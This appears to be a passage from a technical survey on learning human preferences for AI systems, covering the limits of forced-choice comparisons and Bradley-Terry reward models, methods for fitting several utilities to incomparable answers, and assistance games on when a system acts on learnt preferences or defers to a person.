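Even annotators who never feel torn leave out something that the developers need. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred language model from comparisons of responses to the same prompt. Their proof needs only two prompts:

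1. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. They respond identically to everything else.
2. Two possible developers agree on which response to each prompt is better. One cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2.
3. Both developers would give exactly the same answers to every comparison, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

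More data of the same kind would not help. If we treat each prompt as a criterion, the comparisons show only which model is better on each one. They do not restrict the weights, so neither model can be ruled out. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model avoids a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the other gives slightly better responses to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, so a count of wins favours it.

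Bradley-Terry infers the size of an improvement from how often people pick the improved response, so it can fit almost the same gap to a trivial improvement and an important one. For example, nearly everyone would pick a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Because the two frequencies are almost the same, the fitted gaps are too.

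A worst-case result in the survey by Halpern and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The result assumes that each annotator's true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that her picks follow the Bradley-Terry model, where a larger η means she more reliably picks the response she values more. When η is large, the best response can be worth at least about η times as much, averaged over annotators, as the one with the highest fitted reward. No rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Both bounds get worse as annotators become more reliable, because consistent picks reveal less about how strongly annotators prefer one response to another.

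The two-prompt proof does not apply to every kind of comparison. The choice between (7.2, 0) and (0, 2.8) narrowed the range for w because each option scores better on a different criterion. Asking people to compare whole models would also show how much each prompt matters to them, but Whitfill and Slocum think a single judgment could take weeks.

They instead ask how much a person would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labellers stated such amounts for over 25,000 pairs of responses, without actually paying, and reported that each answer took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain pick. In the most direct test, labellers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred, where the models differed only on those prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on picks. In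 the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. (They add up to more than 100% because either model counts as correct when the labeller is indifferent.)

The gain is useful but modest, since picks alone were enough in five out of six cases. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the full data, both methods chose the preferred response about equally often on new examples, 51.6% of the time with amounts and 51.1% with picks. Training on amounts did better when each example was weighted by its stated amount (56.7% against 52.8% for picks) and worse on stylistic differences (55.6% against 66.7%). They intended this trade-off, although weighting by stated amounts favours a method trained on them.

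### Disagreement between annotators

A single reward also has to combine the judgments of people who disagree. If every response could have its own reward and the data covered all pairs, Bradley-Terry would rank responses by Borda score, the share of comparisons a response wins against a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues trace this result to several earlier papers. They explain that the Borda rule, a voting method, favours broadly acceptable responses over those that divide people.

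The rule is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response x to response y. Now add a slightly worse wording of y, which everyone ranks just below y. Response x still wins 60% of its comparisons, but y now averages 70%, because it wins 40% against x and 100% against its copy. This violates the Chernoff condition, because y wins from the larger menu but loses when only x and y are available. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, though it requires someone to decide what counts as close.

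#### Overruling a unanimous preference

Real reward models cannot give each response a reward of its own, because they have to score responses they have never seen. They calculate rewards from features of the response, using the same parameters for all of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar methods then violate two basic conditions:

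- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some weighted sum of the features ranks every pair as a majority does, the fitted reward gives that same ranking.

The example below follows their construction, with specific numbers. Three quarters of the annotators value the two features at 1 and 3 per unit, and the other quarter value them at −1 and 0.

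| Response | Features | Value to 75% | Value to 25% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 5.00 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| P′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.90 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 4.00 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Q′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.90 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | **−0.07** |

Everyone prefers R′ to R, but R′ gets the lower reward. When every annotator compares every pair, Bradley-Terry gives the features weights of about 0.71 and 0.08. These two weights have to fit all fifteen pairs, and the pairs with large differences affect the fit most. In those pairs, the majority prefers the response with more of the first feature, so that feature gets a high weight, and R′ has slightly less of it than R. The fit also violates majority consistency, because the majority's own weights of 1 and 3 would rank every pair as the majority does.

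The data in this example are complete, so sparse comparisons did not cause the failure. With a separate reward for each response, Bradley-Terry would rank R′ above R. Ge and colleagues also construct a different rule that meets both conditions with weighted sums.

Actual reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, so the weighted sum is a simplification. Hollender and Kraiczy later found violations of unanimity in richer classes of reward function too, according to the 2026 survey. These proofs show that violations can occur, but not how often they occur in trained systems.

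### Other questions to ask

Developers could collect several kinds of answer that carry more information than a forced pick.

| Question | What the answer adds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better on each criterion? | Where the criteria conflict | Takes several answers and gives no weights |
| First, second or incomparable? | Avoids recording a preference that does not exist | People may also use the third answer when they are unsure |
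| Which of these are acceptable? | Several surviving options from one menu | The meaning depends on the rule the person follows |
| How much better is it? | Strength of preference | Noise, and people using the scale differently |

Someone may also answer "incomparable" because she cannot tell the options apart. Benavoli and colleagues model a person with a single utility who cannot perceive differences smaller than a threshold, and who declines to choose only when the options are nearly equal in value. Offering "about equally good" as a separate answer might therefore help.

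Asking people for all the options they find acceptable can reveal a lot about their weights. Suppose someone selects A, B and C from the six options. If she is following E-admissibility, her range of weights starts at or below 0.4 and ends at or above 2/3 but below 0.75. If she is following maximality, the range must also start above 0.35, because otherwise she would have kept E. An analyst who assumes the wrong rule may therefore infer the wrong range.

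Ratings of strength can determine a weight exactly, but a small error in a rating can change the weight a lot. If the decision maker says that E's advantage over D is four times C's advantage over E, then 2.5w − 0.65 = 4(w − 0.35), so w = 0.5. If she says three times instead, w = 0.8. Whitfill and Slocum report that earlier researchers avoided ratings because they are noisy, hard to calibrate and mentally demanding. Money gives people a familiar scale, but different people may still use it differently. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that typical differences matter equally to everyone.

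Developers can also learn more without changing the question. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per annotator, developers cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. It can also help to ask people for the best of three responses, or to record how long they take to answer, which may indicate how strong a preference is.

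### A driving experiment with five criteria

In an early study of judgments on separate criteria, *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2020), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues asked 50 people on an online platform to compare five simulated driving policies in pairs. For each pair, participants said which policy they preferred overall and, separately, which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash.

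A cautious policy won the overall comparison, beating each of the other four with 57% to 75% of the answers. It also came first under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. They then used the answers on separate criteria to construct two mixed policies, which switch at random between the five originals. They first had to specify which combinations of scores they would accept, called the target set. For one mixture, they wanted at least 25% of people to favour it over any rival on every criterion, and the shares for aggression and collision risk to total at least 90%. The method finds the mixture that comes closest to the target against its strongest rival.

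Another 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. The table shows how many preferred each mixture to the cautious policy.

| Question | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 22% | 66% |
| More predictable | 32% | 61% |
| Quicker | 76% | 44% |
| More conservative | 20% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 32% | 59% |
| Preferred overall | 29% | **66%** |

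The second mixture, which used the target just described, beat the policy that had won under every set of weights. The first mixture used a different target and lost clearly, so the result depends heavily on the designers' choice of target. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong choice could lead to unexpected behaviour.

The evidence for the second mixture is also weaker than it looks. Its win has a one-sided p-value of 0.03, but the researchers would have counted a win by either mixture as a success. Correcting for two attempts raises the p-value to about 0.06.

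The answers also raise doubts about the method. If people judged a mixture by averaging over its parts, the first group's answers would imply that only 42% prefer the second mixture to the cautious policy overall. Bhatia and colleagues expected averaging to fail for overall preferences, which is partly why they asked about separate criteria, where they assume it holds. But the detailed results suggest it fails there too. For "more conservative", averaging predicts 44%, but the actual share was 71%. Differences between the two groups of participants may explain part of the gap.

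### The case for forced choice

Forced choice takes one click, needs no agreed scale and suits people who can recognise a good response more easily than they can explain why it is good. In the driving study, each pair required six answers instead of one, so developers with a fixed budget have to choose between richer answers and more comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers needed only slightly more time to state an amount, but five labellers are too few to show that this would hold for a large workforce.

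A chatbot has to give some response, so somebody has to settle the trade-off. If an annotator declines to pick, she leaves it to somebody else, perhaps a developer who knows less about the subject. Many forced picks can also reveal her average weight if her weight varies around a stable average, provided the fitted model allows the noise to differ from pair to pair.

Forced choice may also make it harder to avoid work, since an annotator paid per answer could otherwise press "incomparable" without reading either response. But she could also pick at random when forced to choose, and neither Benavoli and colleagues nor Whitfill and Slocum measure how often either happens. Developers could check by including some pairs in which one response is clearly better on every criterion. An annotator who often calls those pairs incomparable is probably not reading them.

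These advantages of forced picks are strongest when one response is better overall and the annotator can see it. Where criteria conflict, a forced pick costs at least as much to collect but is less informative. A reasonable compromise would be to use forced picks for most pairs and, where annotators disagree or change their answers, ask for verdicts on each criterion or for strength of preference.

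## Fitting several utilities to comparisons and choices

A single reward cannot reproduce the answers of people who mark several responses as acceptable or call two responses incomparable. To use such answers, developers have to fit several utilities and rank two options only where all the utilities agree. This is harder than estimating weights for known criteria, because nobody supplies the options' scores, and developers have to infer the utilities, and sometimes how many there are, from the answers.

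### Learning from marked menus

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, propose letting a person mark every option on a menu that she finds acceptable, without having to say which marked option beats an unmarked one. Their program, ChoiceGP, searches for hidden utilities under which the marked options are exactly the undominated ones. This rule has the same form as maximality, but with fitted utilities in place of weighted sums.

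Each option has known features, such as a laptop's speed and weight, and each utility is an unknown function of those features. ChoiceGP starts from a Gaussian process for each utility, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, so that options with similar features tend to have similar utilities and estimates are less certain far from the data. Benavoli and Azzimonti recommend Gaussian processes for preferences partly because they have few settings to tune, so they can learn from small data sets.

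People make mistakes, so the model needs a probability for each possible set of marks. With d utilities, the probability that x appears better than y on all of them is

q(x, y) = Φ((u₁(x) − u₁(y))/σ) × … × Φ((u_d(x) − u_d(y))/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise. The likelihood of a marked menu is the product of these factors:

- For each pair of marked options x and y, the factor is 1 − q(x, y) − q(y, x), the probability that neither beats the other.
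- For each unmarked option y, the factor is 1 minus the product of 1 − q(x, y) over all marked options x. This is the probability that at least one marked option beats y.

For example, suppose the menu is C, D and E, the hidden utilities are the weighted sums at w = 0.28 and w = 0.70, and σ is 0.1. The person marks C and E.

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2.28 | 2.70 |
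| D | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| E | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Only E beats D on both utilities, and q(E, D) is 0.69. But C is just 0.02 below D on the first utility, so q(C, D) is 0.42. The factor for D is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.69)(1 − 0.42) = 0.82. The factor for the pair C and E is 0.76, so the likelihood of the marks is 0.76 × 0.82 = 0.62.

These likelihoods are not quite probabilities when a menu has more than two options. With one utility and three equally good options, each of the three possible single marks gets 1/4, so the total is 3/4 instead of 1. The formula still ranks explanations sensibly, but its values need care when read as forecasts.

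Multiplying the likelihoods of all the menus and combining them with the Gaussian processes gives a posterior distribution over the utilities. The exact posterior has no convenient form, so ChoiceGP approximates it with a normal distribution. A developer can then draw many sets of utilities from the approximation and count how often a given option on a new menu is undominated.

### Letting the data choose the number of utilities

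ChoiceGP fits one utility, then two, then three, and stops when its leave-one-out predictions no longer improve. To score these predictions, it computes the log probability of each menu's marks under a model fitted to all the other menus, then adds up the results. Refitting the model for every menu would be slow, so the program draws samples from the full fit and gives less weight to those that made the omitted marks likely. It also smooths the largest weights, since a few extreme ones could dominate the estimate.

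Benavoli and colleagues first tried this on two utilities of a single input, cos(2x) and −sin(2x). With only 50 menus of three options, the scores were −882 for one utility, −34 for two, −42 for three and −50 for four, so the method correctly chose two. It also chose two with larger menus and with 150 menus.

A single utility gives any pair of marked options the factor 1 − Φ(z) − Φ(−z), which is always zero. One menu with two marks is therefore enough to rule out a single utility, so its very low score adds little information. That score is presumably finite only because the program uses a numerical floor. Choosing between two, three and four utilities is harder because the gaps between their scores are small.

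### Tests on simulated choices

ChoiceGP's main competitor was a neural network that Karlson Pfannschmidt and Eyke Hüllermeier designed for the same task in 2020. ChoiceGP predicted new choices significantly better than the network on ten standard optimisation problems, with 40,960 simulated menus of ten options. The network often failed to find utilities that fitted even the training data. Both programs received the true number of utilities in advance.

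Another test used five real data sets with three measured outputs each. In one, on 3D printing, the outputs were the roughness, tension strength and elongation of the printed part. For each pair of options, a simulated person marked one option if it was better on all three outputs, and otherwise marked both. Three rival methods could learn only from pairs with a single pick, so for those methods Benavoli and colleagues picked one option from each conflicting pair, either the one that was better on most outputs or one chosen by coin toss.

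| Data set | Score with 2 utilities | Score with 3 | Score with 4 | ChoiceGP accuracy | Best rival, majority | Best rival, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | −186 | **−152** | −160 | 90% | 87% | 74% |
| EDM | −138 | **−136** | −158 | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| Jura | −254 | **−194** | −207 | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| Slump | −211 | **−179** | −199 | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| Vehicle | −272 | **−174** | −179 | 93% | 90% | 80% |

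ChoiceGP had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons and found the right number of utilities on every data set. But ChoiceGP had to predict that a pair would conflict, while the other methods had to predict which option would win. If coin tosses also decided the winners of conflicting test pairs, as seems likely, no method could predict them, and the last column is weak evidence of the other methods' quality. The majority column is a fairer comparison. There, ChoiceGP leads by three to five points on four data sets and trails by two points on the fifth.

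These tests used real measurements, but the formula that ChoiceGP assumes, rather than people, produced the choices from them. The results show that the method can recover several utilities when they exist. They do not show whether people's choices follow such a pattern.

Benavoli and Azzimonti have since included the method in a tutorial with a software library. They also added a model for people who mark the options that are best on at least one utility, as E-admissibility does. The original model would have to treat some of these people's answers as mistakes, because E-admissibility violates Expansion. In their later paper on forced choices, Benavoli and colleagues also use a choice function to describe what an AI system observes about a person, with a retailer's refund decisions as the example.

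### Comparisons with four answers

Drago and colleagues work with comparisons of two recorded runs, which a person can call better, worse, equal or incomparable. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the first run's advantages on d utilities, and let m be their average. The spread of the advantages is

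s = √((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²).

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First run is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| First run is worse | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γs + β |

The parameters α and β set how readily the person says "equal" and "incomparable", and the conflict parameter γ sets how much the spread matters. With one utility and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to a 1970 extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. Removing the "equal" answer as well gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

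Suppose there are two utilities, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the advantages are (3, 3), the spread is zero and the four scores are 3, −3, 0.5 and 0. The probability of "better" is then e³/(e³ + e⁻³ + e^0.5 + 1) = 20.09/22.78, or 88%. If the advantages are (3, −3), they cancel, so the first two scores are 0, but the spread is 4.24 and the probability of "incomparable" is 95%.

| Advantages | γ | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
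|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| (3, −3) | 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 30% | 2% | 11% | 57% |
| (3, −3) | 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| (3, 0) | 0.5 | 48% | 2% | 18% | 31% |

In the third row, a run with advantages (3, 0) is better on one utility and no worse on the other, so the two utilities don't conflict. Yet the most likely answer is "incomparable". This problem arises because the spread measures how much the advantages differ in size, not whether they have opposite signs.

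#### Limits on the conflict parameter

Drago and colleagues require four things of any such model. "Better" must be the most likely answer when the advantages are equal and very large, "worse" when they are equal and very negative, and "equal" when they are all zero. "Incomparable" must be the most likely when the advantages are equally large but differ in sign. Their model satisfies all four if α > 0, β ≤ 0 and

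γ > (d − 2)√d / (4√(d − 1)).

This lower limit is 0 for two utilities and 0.306 for three. The value for three comes from the case where their advantages are (x, x, −x). The score for "better" is then x/2 and the spread is 1.63x, so for large x, "incomparable" scores highest only if γ exceeds 0.5/1.63.

Avoiding the problem with (3, 0) also requires an upper limit on γ. Whenever one run dominates the other, "better" should be more likely than "incomparable", which with d utilities requires γ < √d/(2√(d − 1)). For two utilities the upper limit is 0.707, so γ = 1 fails and γ = 0.5 passes. For three it is 0.612. For four, both limits equal 0.577, leaving no value between them, and for more than four the lower limit exceeds the upper one. The model can therefore be consistent with dominance only with two or three utilities.

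### Why the loss cannot be convex

As with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, fitting means minimising the loss, which is the sum of −log P over the recorded answers. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more utilities, no model that meets their four requirements has a loss that is convex in the advantages for every answer. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For linear utilities, convexity would let an optimiser follow the slope downwards without getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

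The proof looks at advantages of (x, −x) as x runs from very negative to very positive, and supposes that the loss is convex for every answer:

1. "Incomparable" must be the most likely of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 25% and its loss levels off. A convex function that levels off at both ends is flat. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability p along the whole line.
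2. At x = 0, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is below 50%.
3. The probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would prevent it from being higher at x = 0 than at that end, where it is below p.
4. "Better" and "worse" then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Each must stay below p, so each keeps a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses also level off at both ends, so these probabilities are constant too.
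5. With the other three probabilities constant, "equal" is constant as well, and its value is zero. But it has to be the most likely answer at x = 0, which is a contradiction.

In the worked example with γ = 1, the loss for an "incomparable" answer is 0.05 at (3, −3), 1.54 at (0, 0) and 0.05 at (−3, 3). The loss has two separate low regions with higher values between them, because the answer shows that the criteria conflict but not which criterion favours which run. With thousands of answers, the assignments of criteria to runs have to be consistent with each other, and an optimiser can settle on a combination that fits some answers but not others.

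### What the error bounds guarantee

Drago and colleagues bound the gap between the true and the fitted probabilities of the four answers, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They assume that each utility is a weighted sum of k known features. If the optimiser finds the best possible fit, the gap is at most of the order of

R·Λ·d^(3/2)·k/√N,

where N is the number of comparisons, R bounds the size of the parameters and Λ bounds how far the features of two runs can differ. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Going from two utilities to three takes about 3.4 times as many for the same bound.

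The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it gives a rate, not a sample size. In the paper's example, with two utilities, 25 features and 5,000 comparisons, the formula gives about 1 even if R and Λ are as small as the theory allows. For comparison, assigning each answer a probability of 25% without looking at any data never produces a gap above 1.39.

If the optimiser stops at a local minimum, the bound has an extra term that is proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. The answers that reveal the conflicts can therefore also keep the optimiser from reaching the global minimum. For two utilities, Drago and colleagues avoid the extra term by solving a finite number of convex problems and taking the best solution. They leave the case of three utilities open.

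### What the answers cannot identify

Even unlimited data would not determine the utilities. The four scores depend only on the sum and spread of the advantages, so any change to the utilities that preserves both leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. With two utilities, the only such change is to swap them, which is harmless because the labels are arbitrary.

With three utilities, infinitely many sets of values fit equally well. For example, an analyst could replace every option's three utilities by twice their average minus the utility itself, and the model would fit exactly as well as before. This would change one option's advantages over another from (3, 0, 0) to (−1, 2, 2), which have the same sum, 3, and the same spread, 2.45. The first option dominates the second before the change, but afterwards each is better on at least one utility. A surviving set computed from the fitted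 utilities could therefore drop an option that belongs in it or keep one that does not.

The answers also don't determine γ, because a larger γ with a proportionally smaller spread gives the same scores. Drago and colleagues advise fixing γ at or above its true value, but too high a value makes the fit understate the conflict between the utilities. Suppose the true utilities are the two scores of the six options and the analyst sets γ at two and a half times its true value. Every weighting of the fitted utilities then corresponds to a true weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Option F is the single best option only when the true weight is above 0.75, so no weighting of the fitted utilities makes it the best.

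The sum of the utilities is still identified however many there are, so the option that is best at equal weights is too. With two utilities and γ set high enough, every option that is best under some weighting of the fitted utilities is also best under some weighting of the true ones. With three, this holds near equal weights. Further from equal weights, a chosen option may be dominated, but no alternative improves every utility by more than a quarter of the largest range of any utility. With more than three utilities, the guarantees are not useful.

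### Evidence for the four-answer model

In the paper's only experiment, a simulated agent moves for 20 steps on a five-by-five grid. A simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs of runs. Her answers were generated from the model itself with γ = 0.5, and the program was given this value. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and staying near the top row, the program recovered both utilities up to a constant shift. With a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two utilities, as the theory predicts. Drago and colleagues present this as an illustration and leave a thorough evaluation to future work.

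The cited behavioural studies support the premise more than the formula. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are about equally attractive. In a 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who were free to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. None of these studies tests whether the spread of the advantages is the right measure of conflict, and Dhar's result suggests that some people may say "incomparable" when they mean "equal".

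### If people weight the criteria before they answer

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that the person resolves any conflict between criteria before answering. She adds up each run's scores on the criteria using hidden weights w₁, …, w_d, compares the two sums, and picks a run with the ordinary Bradley-Terry probabilities. The gap in reward is η(w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d), where δᵢ is the difference between the two runs on criterion i and η measures how reliable she is.

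Under this model, with equal weights, she picks each run half the time whether the advantages are (3, −3) or (0, 0). The four-answer model separates these cases, since with γ = 1 the probability of "incomparable" is 95% in the first and 22% in the second. If the first criterion has a weight of 0.7 and the advantages are (3, −3), she picks the first run 77% of the time under the hidden-weighting model, and her answers again don't show that she gave up something on the second criterion.

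Cherukuri and Lala show that the number of comparisons needed to estimate the weights to within ε grows in proportion to d/ε², if the comparisons vary in every direction. Learning the utilities takes many more comparisons. But their proof assumes that each run's score on every criterion is known, although the stated aim is to recover hidden rewards. If the scores are hidden too, picks made with one fixed set of weights cannot reveal them, because a single utility equal to the weighted sum explains the same picks equally well.

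The model suits a person who trades off measurable criteria at a stable rate. If she has no stable rate, the model returns one anyway. Drago and colleagues also discuss an approach by Ni Mu and colleagues, who tell the person which weights to use and ask which run is better under them. This removes the ambiguity between utilities, but she has to apply numerical weights to criteria she may never have quantified.

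### What a few answers leave open

The remaining uncertainty depends mostly on how much has to be estimated. Hidden weighting with two known criteria has one unknown weight. Suppose this weight is 0.49, η is 1, and the person repeatedly chooses between A and B, two of the six options, with independent errors. After ten answers, an approximate 95% interval for the weight runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so B could still be the best of the six. After forty, the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.57, throughout which only C is best.

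The four-answer model has to learn d utilities over k features, which means 50 numbers in the two-objective grid. To identify them as far as the theory permits, the comparisons must cover at least k(k + 1)/2 different combinations of feature differences, or 325 for 25 features. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward needs only 25. The data must also include the same kind of difference at two sizes, because otherwise the analyst cannot distinguish real conflict from a general tendency to answer "incomparable".

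ChoiceGP shows how uncertain its fitted utilities are. In the example with two waves, the 95% bands around them were wider with 50 menus than with 150. Menus of five options were harder to learn from than menus of three, because an unmarked option may have lost to any of the marked ones. Short menus therefore seem better when there are few answers, although each one covers fewer options.

#### The number of criteria

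Small data sets rarely show how many utilities a person has. If she marks every option on a menu, two utilities that rank the options in opposite orders explain her answer, even if she considered ten criteria. More generally, if the utilities can assign any values to the options, two utilities can reproduce any pattern of dominance among five or fewer options.

Six options can require three utilities. Suppose the options are a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and each b beats the two a's with a different number but is incomparable with the a that shares its number. For each incomparable pair, some utility must rank the a above the b. No single utility can do this for two pairs. For the first two, it would have to rank a₁ above b₁, b₁ above a₂, a₂ above b₂, and b₂ above a₁, which is a cycle. The three pairs therefore need three different utilities. A few random comparisons are unlikely to contain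 this pattern.

Features help, because a smooth function cannot take arbitrary values, but the evidence can still be weak. On the EDM data, three utilities beat two by only 2 points of log score, although the simulated choices contained no errors. Drago and colleagues suggest testing on held-out answers when designers do not know the number of criteria. If the number remains uncertain, fitting one utility too many seems safer than one too few. In one of the ChoiceGP simulations with three true utilities, accuracy rose until the model had three utilities and then stayed level. With too few utilities, the model cannot represent some real conflicts, and the fitted ranking may rule out options that the person would have kept.

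#### Careless answers

An "incomparable" answer from someone who did not read the question looks like evidence of a conflict between the utilities. Suppose one run is better by 0.5 on both utilities, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0. A careful person calls the runs incomparable 20% of the time. Someone who answers a fifth of the questions "incomparable" without reading them, and the rest carefully, does so 36% of the time. If the other parameters stay fixed, the model reproduces the second person's answers exactly with advantages of 1.07 and −0.07. The run that was better on both utilities now appears slightly worse on one, so a set-valued rule would no longer reject the other run. A higher β could account for the careless answers, but the model requires β to be at most zero.

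ChoiceGP has no separate parameter for careless marks. If one option is better by three times the noise σ on both of two utilities, the likelihood of marking both options is about 0.3%. A few such marks can therefore outweigh many sound ones, and the program can fit them only by distorting the utilities, raising the noise or adding another utility. Raising the noise does not remove the false conflict between utilities. When the noise is much larger than every difference, the model's probability that both options are marked is one half with two utilities and three quarters with three.

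Hidden weighting avoids this error because it has no "incomparable" answer. With this method, careless answers are random picks, which pull the fitted advantages towards zero and make the person look less decisive than she is. For the other two methods, developers could measure the rate of careless answers on test pairs with an obvious winner and add it to the likelihood as a separate cause of "incomparable" answers and double marks.

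## When a system should act on learnt preferences and when it should defer

A program that has learnt someone's preferences can act on them, leave things as they are, or hand the decision back to that person. Suppose a retailer's support software assists an employee who would normally refund a customer at once, and the software proposes having the customer return the product for inspection first. The software can request the return, let the refund go through, or show the employee the proposal and let her accept or reject it.

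Computer scientists call this an assistance game, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this version in 2017. The system's only aim is to maximise the person's utility, but it has to infer that utility from her behaviour. Benavoli and colleagues add an explicit learning step. The system first uses some of the person's choices to fit a probability distribution over her possible utilities. It then acts, does nothing or defers.

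### One utility and a fallible person

Let u(x) be the value of the proposed option and u(o) the value of the status quo. If the system defers to someone who makes no mistakes, she picks the better of the two. On average, this is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, because

E[max(u(x), u(o))] ≥ max(E[u(x)], E[u(o)]).

If the system already knows her utility, the two sides are equal and deferring gains nothing. Benavoli and colleagues then make the person fallible by adding a random error with standard deviation σ to her judgement of each option. A system that knows her utility now does better by choosing for her, unless the options are equally good.

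For example, suppose the status quo is option B and the system proposes C, which is worth 5w − 2 more than B. Acting gains 0.45 on average whether all weights from 0.28 to 0.70 are equally likely or the system is sure that w is 0.49. The table shows the average gain from deferring.

| Person's error σ | System sure that w = 0.49 | System knows only the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
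| 1 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The uncertain system should defer when σ is 0.3 but act when σ is 1. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a fallible person.

A system that knew her utility would do no harm by acting on it, but one that treats an estimate from a few choices as exact can do harm because it has no reason to check. If the true weight is 0.28, replacing B with C lowers her utility by 0.60. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue against learners that give only a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do.

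They also ran 1,000 simulations with one utility. Each simulation drew a random utility, generated 30 noisy preferences with σ = 1, and passed them to four learners. The learner that kept only the most probable utility never deferred, as the theorem implies. The more useful finding is that the other three made similar decisions although they represented uncertainty in different ways, so approximations that need little computation work about as well as those that need more. The published results count decisions and do not measure how much value the simulated people gained.

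The theorem also assumes that the system has accurate information about how error-prone the person is, and that its assessment of the facts matches hers. If the software and the employee reach different conclusions about whether the customer is lying, the guarantee can fail even if both are working toward the same outcome. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to later work. They show that the person has no reason to misstate her preferences to a system that serves only her, but they expect that deception could arise when several people or systems are involved.

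### Which option to propose

When a system defers, the person sees only its proposal and the status quo, so the choice of proposal matters too. Benavoli and colleagues compare several ways to choose the proposal. One maximises the expected improvement, and another, which they call "corporate", maximises the chance that the person accepts.

These can give different answers. Suppose the status quo is F and all weights from 0.28 to 0.70 are equally likely. A is better than F at every weight, so the corporate strategy is to propose A, for an average gain of 0.10. C is better than F at 94% of the weights, and offering it gains 0.64 on average if the person choosing makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the corporate strategy leads to many rounds of messages, and that companies with pay-per-use subscriptions profit from frequent use.

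### Several utilities

If a person has several utilities, forcing her to choose between incomparable options makes her look error-prone, and a system without uncertainty will not defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let her say that options are incomparable. When the system defers, she accepts its proposal only if it dominates the status quo, and otherwise keeps what she has. They state that if she makes no mistakes, deferring to her is then never dominated, so neither acting nor doing nothing is better than deferring on every utility.

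This is correct if the system knows her utilities, but an uncertain system seems to need a further condition. Suppose there are two utilities, and the proposal's gain on each is independently normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting gains an average of 1 on each utility. If the system defers, she accepts only when both gains are positive, which happens 71% of the time. Deferring therefore gains an average of 0.91 on each utility, so acting dominates it.

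The proof applies the inequality for one utility to each utility separately. This would require her to get the higher value on every utility, but she can choose only one option. The result holds if she settles incomparable cases with fixed positive weights instead of always keeping the status quo, because deferring then maximises the weighted sum. Benavoli and colleagues did not simulate the game with several utilities.

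### What the surviving set adds

The assistance game compares one proposal with the status quo and requires probabilities for the person's possible utilities. A set-valued rule selects from a whole menu of options and requires only the set of utilities compatible with the learnt preferences. If the rule leaves one option, the system acts on it. If it leaves several, the system can ask another question, return the decision to the person or offer the remaining options as a list.

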